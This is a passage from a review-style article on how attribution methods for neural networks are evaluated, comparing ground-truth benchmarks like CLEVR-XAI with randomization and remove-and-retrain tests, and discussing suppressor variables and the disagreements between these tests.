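Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions, then reported that same score. With nearly 40,000 questions, luck can't have inflated the results much. The settings also carried over to the complex questions, though these use the same pictures. The larger problems are that the table shows each method at its best, which users without masks won't get, and that methods with more variants had more chances to improve.

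Samek, a member of the team and one of the inventors of LRP, the winning method, told BIFOLD that the team was "extremely happy" to find it among the best methods. The team could not have drawn the masks to suit LRP, because a program draws them and the dataset is public. But it did choose the network and the versions of LRP to try. The simpler version, which uses one rule throughout, still scored 0.80, so LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients does not depend on the special rule for pixels. The lead does depend on the positive-only rule, so the result is better evidence for LRP with that rule than for LRP in general.

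### One method, three networks

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023), Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues argue that comparing heatmaps with masks mainly measures the quality of the model. They trained a network to recognise lung conditions and other abnormalities in chest X-rays, then trained two copies of it further, rewarding one for Grad-CAM heatmaps that fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined and the other for heatmaps that fell outside them.

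For one abnormality, a widening of the central part of the chest, 36% of the original network's heatmaps hit the outlined area, compared with 93% for the copy trained towards the outlines and 0% for the copy trained away from them. Yet both copies detected the condition equally well, with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.83 for the original. Grading Grad-CAM by its hit rate would have given the same method three very different grades. It is unclear whether the extra training changed what the networks used or only what Grad-CAM displayed.

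The objection is weaker against CLEVR-XAI, which compares all the methods on one network, so the gap between LRP's 0.85 and Gradient's 0.49 can't come from a difference between networks. But the 0.85 partly reflects the network, and another network might produce a different ranking, as happened with the language models in 2025.

Baniecki and colleagues also repeated the experiment with four other methods, using Arras's two accuracy scores. Training towards or away from the outlines changed LRP's scores least, and in most cases hardly at all. That could mean LRP is harder to manipulate, or that it responds less to real changes in the network.

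### Ground truth defined by the data

Other critics accept testing against known answers but define the right answer differently. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) hold that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with what the model is supposed to predict. Their co-author Klaus-Robert Müller helped invent LRP.

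In their medical example, a blood marker is the sum of a disease signal and a baseline that differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. If the signal is 5 and the baseline is 3, the marker is 8. A model that has the patient's baseline as an input can subtract it and recover the signal exactly, 8 − 3 = 5. The baseline is called a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction without being predictive by itself. LRP and Gradient×Input would give the marker a relevance of 8 and the baseline −3, but under this definition any relevance for the baseline is an error.

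In Arras's subtraction task, the network also computes a difference, and the correct explanation must give the second number negative relevance. Only the data differ between the two cases, so a method that examines just the network and one input can't tell them apart. Arras and her co-authors drew the two numbers at random, so a large second number by itself makes a low result more likely, whereas the patient's baseline is already part of the marker, and subtracting it only cancels it out.

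In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list LRP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients among the methods that give relevance to suppressors. Some methods avoid this in simple cases, but they rely on assumptions such as linearity, and they either do not apply to non-linear models or have done worse in tests on non-linear data.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the question to neural networks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures in small images with three kinds of background. One was blurred noise, in which pixels outside a figure vary together with pixels inside it and can act as suppressors. They compared 16 methods, using several scores, one of which closely follows relevance mass accuracy. Popular methods often did no better than random heatmaps or simple edge detectors, which don't use the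 network.

These results look very different from LRP's 0.85, but some of the gap may come from the settings, because Clark and colleagues generally kept each method's defaults, whereas Arras and her co-authors tuned theirs. The backgrounds also matter. Clark and colleagues criticise most earlier benchmarks for excluding realistic correlations between object and background, and CLEVR-XAI's plain grey surface leaves little room for them. Some may remain, because the direction of the light varies from scene to scene and a network could use the surface's brightness to correct an object's apparent colour. Relevance on the surface would then be faithful to the network, but CLEVR-XAI would count it as a mistake.

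Both verdicts on LRP can be right because the tests measure different things. CLEVR-XAI tests whether a method finds the part of the input that the network used for its answer. The tests with suppressors check whether the highlighted inputs carry information about the target. An engineer checking the medical model would want to know that it subtracts the baseline, but a doctor who saw the same heatmap might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

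Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether such a model "uses" the baseline. If someone changes only the baseline, from 3 to 4, the output falls from 5 to 4, which suggests that the model uses it. But in a real patient with a baseline of 4, the marker would read 9 and the output would still be 5. Whether the baseline should receive any relevance depends on which of these changes an explanation is meant to describe. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to define formally what users should learn from an explanation before designing methods or benchmarks.

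## How randomization, retraining and faithfulness tests disagree

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain proposed two ways to test attribution methods on ordinary photographs, which have no known correct heatmap. The first randomizes the network's weights and checks that the heatmap changes. The second, ROAR, deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and trains a new network on what is left. Some methods that do badly on these tests do fairly well on CLEVR-XAI, while Grad-CAM passes the randomization test but comes last on CLEVR-XAI.

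### Scrambling weights and labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that if a heatmap stays the same when the weights become random, it can't help anyone debug the network. They compute a heatmap, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, compute the heatmap again, and continue down the network until every layer is random. Their largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3, took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others intact.

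For the second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the heatmaps show nothing about how images relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

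They compare two heatmaps using rank correlation, which measures whether the same pixels rank high in both. They compute it once with the signs of the relevances and once without. They also use SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, and a measure that compares the heatmaps' edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. The heatmaps from both failing methods hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several randomization steps, but the signed correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input image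 remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradient is.

Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, SSIM put its heatmaps close to those of the two methods that failed.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the worry that Arras later raised about pixel-flipping. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information therefore remained, and most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

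ROAR therefore includes retraining. For each attribution method, Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in both the training and the test images. They then trained five networks from scratch on each version and averaged their accuracy. Replacing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should remove information a network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better method. They compared the methods with a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

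They first checked the procedure on artificial data with a known answer. Each example had 16 features that shared a random disturbance, and only four of them also carried a signal about the label. They considered the worst possible ranking to be one that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began to remove the four informative features.

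Hooker and colleagues take this as an argument for retraining, but it also supports Arras's objection to ROAR. The 12 features are suppressor variables, like the patient's baseline in the medical example. A linear model fitted to these data gives them weight because they let it subtract the disturbance from the other four. The original model used them, so its fall in accuracy was not an artefact. The retrained model performed well without them because it could cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore measures how much the removed features add to the remaining ones, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them.

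### Conflicting results

The table shows the results next to the CLEVR-XAI scores for simple questions. The ROAR column gives accuracy on ImageNet after 90% of pixels are removed, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Accuracy after ROAR (%) | CLEVR-XAI mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes | 66.8 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | passes | – | 0.09 |
| Guided Backpropagation | fails | 70.4 | 0.58 |
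| Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline stays | 68.2 | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | – | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking | – | 63.5 | – |

Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomization and retraining tests, which both alter the model, are too far removed from the prediction that the heatmap is supposed to explain. This is a reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't explain why a particular method does better or worse.

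Guided Backpropagation's good score on CLEVR-XAI cannot refute a finding that it is insensitive to the network's weights, because the benchmark uses one trained network and no copy with scrambled weights. But the score does limit how insensitive the method can be. The target covers 428 pixels on average and all the objects together cover 2,654, so a method that spread its relevance evenly over the objects would put about 16% on the target. Guided Backpropagation puts 58% there. The question determines the target and enters the network only above the image-processing layers, so the heatmap must depend to some extent on what happens in the upper layers.

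Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer a better explanation of the conflict. They made images containing several objects and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. The failure in the original test may therefore be due in large part to its use of photographs with one main object, whose edges stand out whether or not the network has learned anything.

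The coarse grid explains part of Grad-CAM's low score, as its better results on large targets suggest, but probably not all of it. Even for targets of more than 1,000 pixels, which cover about three grid cells, only 29% of the relevance falls on the target. A single active cell centred on such an object should keep most of its relevance inside the object after enlargement. Averaging LRP's heatmaps over the same grid and scoring them again would directly test how much the grid lowers the score.

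Some of the disagreement about Integrated Gradients comes from the settings used. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline, and the method also did badly on CLEVR-XAI with that baseline. They ranked pixels by signed relevance, so a pixel with strong negative relevance counted as the least important. When they squared the relevances first, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient all did slightly better than random.

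The shape of a heatmap also affects its ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a new network can often guess from their neighbours. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was near the top in ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, whereas deleting 70% of the pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy. Blurring the heatmaps of the paper's own method raised its result to about Grad-CAM's level, even though blurring adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise finds a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

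So Grad-CAM's coarseness helps it in ROAR and hurts it on CLEVR-XAI. Neither result is a clean measure of how faithful it is.

### Why noise passes the randomization test

The most detailed criticism of the randomization test comes from Arras's own institute, and its authors include several inventors of LRP. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a heatmap of pure noise scores very well. SSIM compares small patches of two heatmaps, A and B, by this formula:

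SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean relevance in a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Lower similarity is a better score on this test, so noise scores almost as well as possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be why gradient methods score well.

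The second criticism is that a network with scrambled upper layers still does much of what it did before. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't use it, whether or not their weights are random. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

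Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. LRP's heatmap barely changed, as would be expected of a faithful heatmap.

These arguments are strongest when the lower layers are intact. But Adebayo and colleagues kept randomizing layers until every weight was random, and Guided Backpropagation's explanations still hardly changed, which intact lower layers cannot explain.

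Binder and colleagues also cite a perturbation test in which Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. They replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph, one after another, with blurred copies. Blurring disturbs an image less than coloured noise does, but Arras's objection to altered data still applies. They admit that the test is imperfect and that its result depends on how the image is altered. The result supports CLEVR-XAI's assessment of Guided Backpropagation, but not its high ranking of Integrated Gradients.

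They accept Adebayo's basic requirement that changing a model's behaviour should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling has any effect on the explanation, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and a clear failure is still a serious warning.

### Can LRP lose track of the answer?

Leon Sixt and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). According to Arras and colleagues, Sixt's team found that several methods, including LRP and Guided Backpropagation, give explanations that don't depend on the parameters of the upper layers. The team started with random relevance in a high layer, passed it downward and measured how similar the results became.

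This can happen when a rule passes on only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the left neuron is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts on the right ends up split almost the same way, so after enough layers the heatmap no longer shows where the relevance began.

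Arras and her co-authors reply that LRP assigns relevance to the right object, and more often when the network is confident. They suggest that the problem may dominate only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer one.

This is only a partial answer. If LRP had lost all information from the layers that combine image and question, it could hardly have put 85% of its relevance on the target. But the last three layers only turn that combined information into an answer. If LRP did not reflect what happens in those layers, its heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber" could be identical, and both could still mark the right sphere. CLEVR-XAI would not detect this failure, because the mask is the same for either answer. Comparing the heatmaps for two possible answers to the same question would detect it.

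Using a different LRP rule may resolve the disagreement. Arras and colleagues also tried the plain rule, which keeps negative contributions, in those last three layers. It scored about as well as the positive-only version or slightly worse. They note that other researchers had found such mixtures of rules better at separating classes in ordinary image classifiers.

### Revised tests and old habits

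Hedström and colleagues have since developed two revised versions of the randomization test, which Höhne describes in *Explaining4.0*, the report of a German research project that ended in 2024. One averages heatmaps over slightly altered inputs to reduce noise. The other scrambles all the weights and measures how much the heatmap's complexity changes, instead of comparing patches. A heatmap of pure noise is equally complex before and after the scrambling, so it should no longer have an advantage.

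The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer procedure to a new method and treats low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Given Binder's result, low similarity alone can't support that conclusion.

Baer et al. (2025) examine whether the results of perturbation tests depend on the class a network predicts in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. For example, if a network treats a flat line as class A, replacing important points with zero pushes every series towards A. The score of a series already in A may then hardly fall, however good the explanation is.

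A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), compares perturbation scores with scores based on known answers, using artificial data. The two often disagree about which class has the better explanations. The study applies both kinds of score to the same networks, whereas Arras compared arithmetic with film reviews, so it is stronger evidence that perturbation can mislead. However, the time series are simple, and the study covers only two network designs and three attribution methods.

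Höhne also reports that small changes to a test's settings can make a chosen method look better or worse. To address this, the project checks whether a method keeps its rank across many settings. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sort the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and find no agreed standard.

### Inner parts and human readers

Known answers are harder to obtain for the inside of a network, because knowing which word is the subject of a verb doesn't tell us which neuron should carry that information. LRP still gives every neuron a relevance, and ALTI-Logit can score attention heads. Arras and colleagues note that researchers have isolated the parts of language models responsible for certain tasks, but only with a lot of manual work. An automated search called ACDC can miss some of those parts.

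One solution is to build the mechanism first, as Hao did with small LSTMs. Benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB (2025) extend this approach to transformers with planted or known mechanisms. Anyone can then check a method's score for an inner part against the mechanism. As with Hao's networks, a good result shows that a method works on a mechanism someone already understands, but a large model may contain mechanisms that no one understands yet.

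Tests with known answers check whether an explanation reflects the model, but not whether it helps people understand the model. Earlier studies disagree about whether explanations help. Some found that they make people rely on an AI system whether or not it is right, and others that they reduce misplaced reliance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether more correct explanations improve understanding. The researchers vary the correctness of explanations in a task with artificial time series, and measure understanding by how well participants can predict the model's output.
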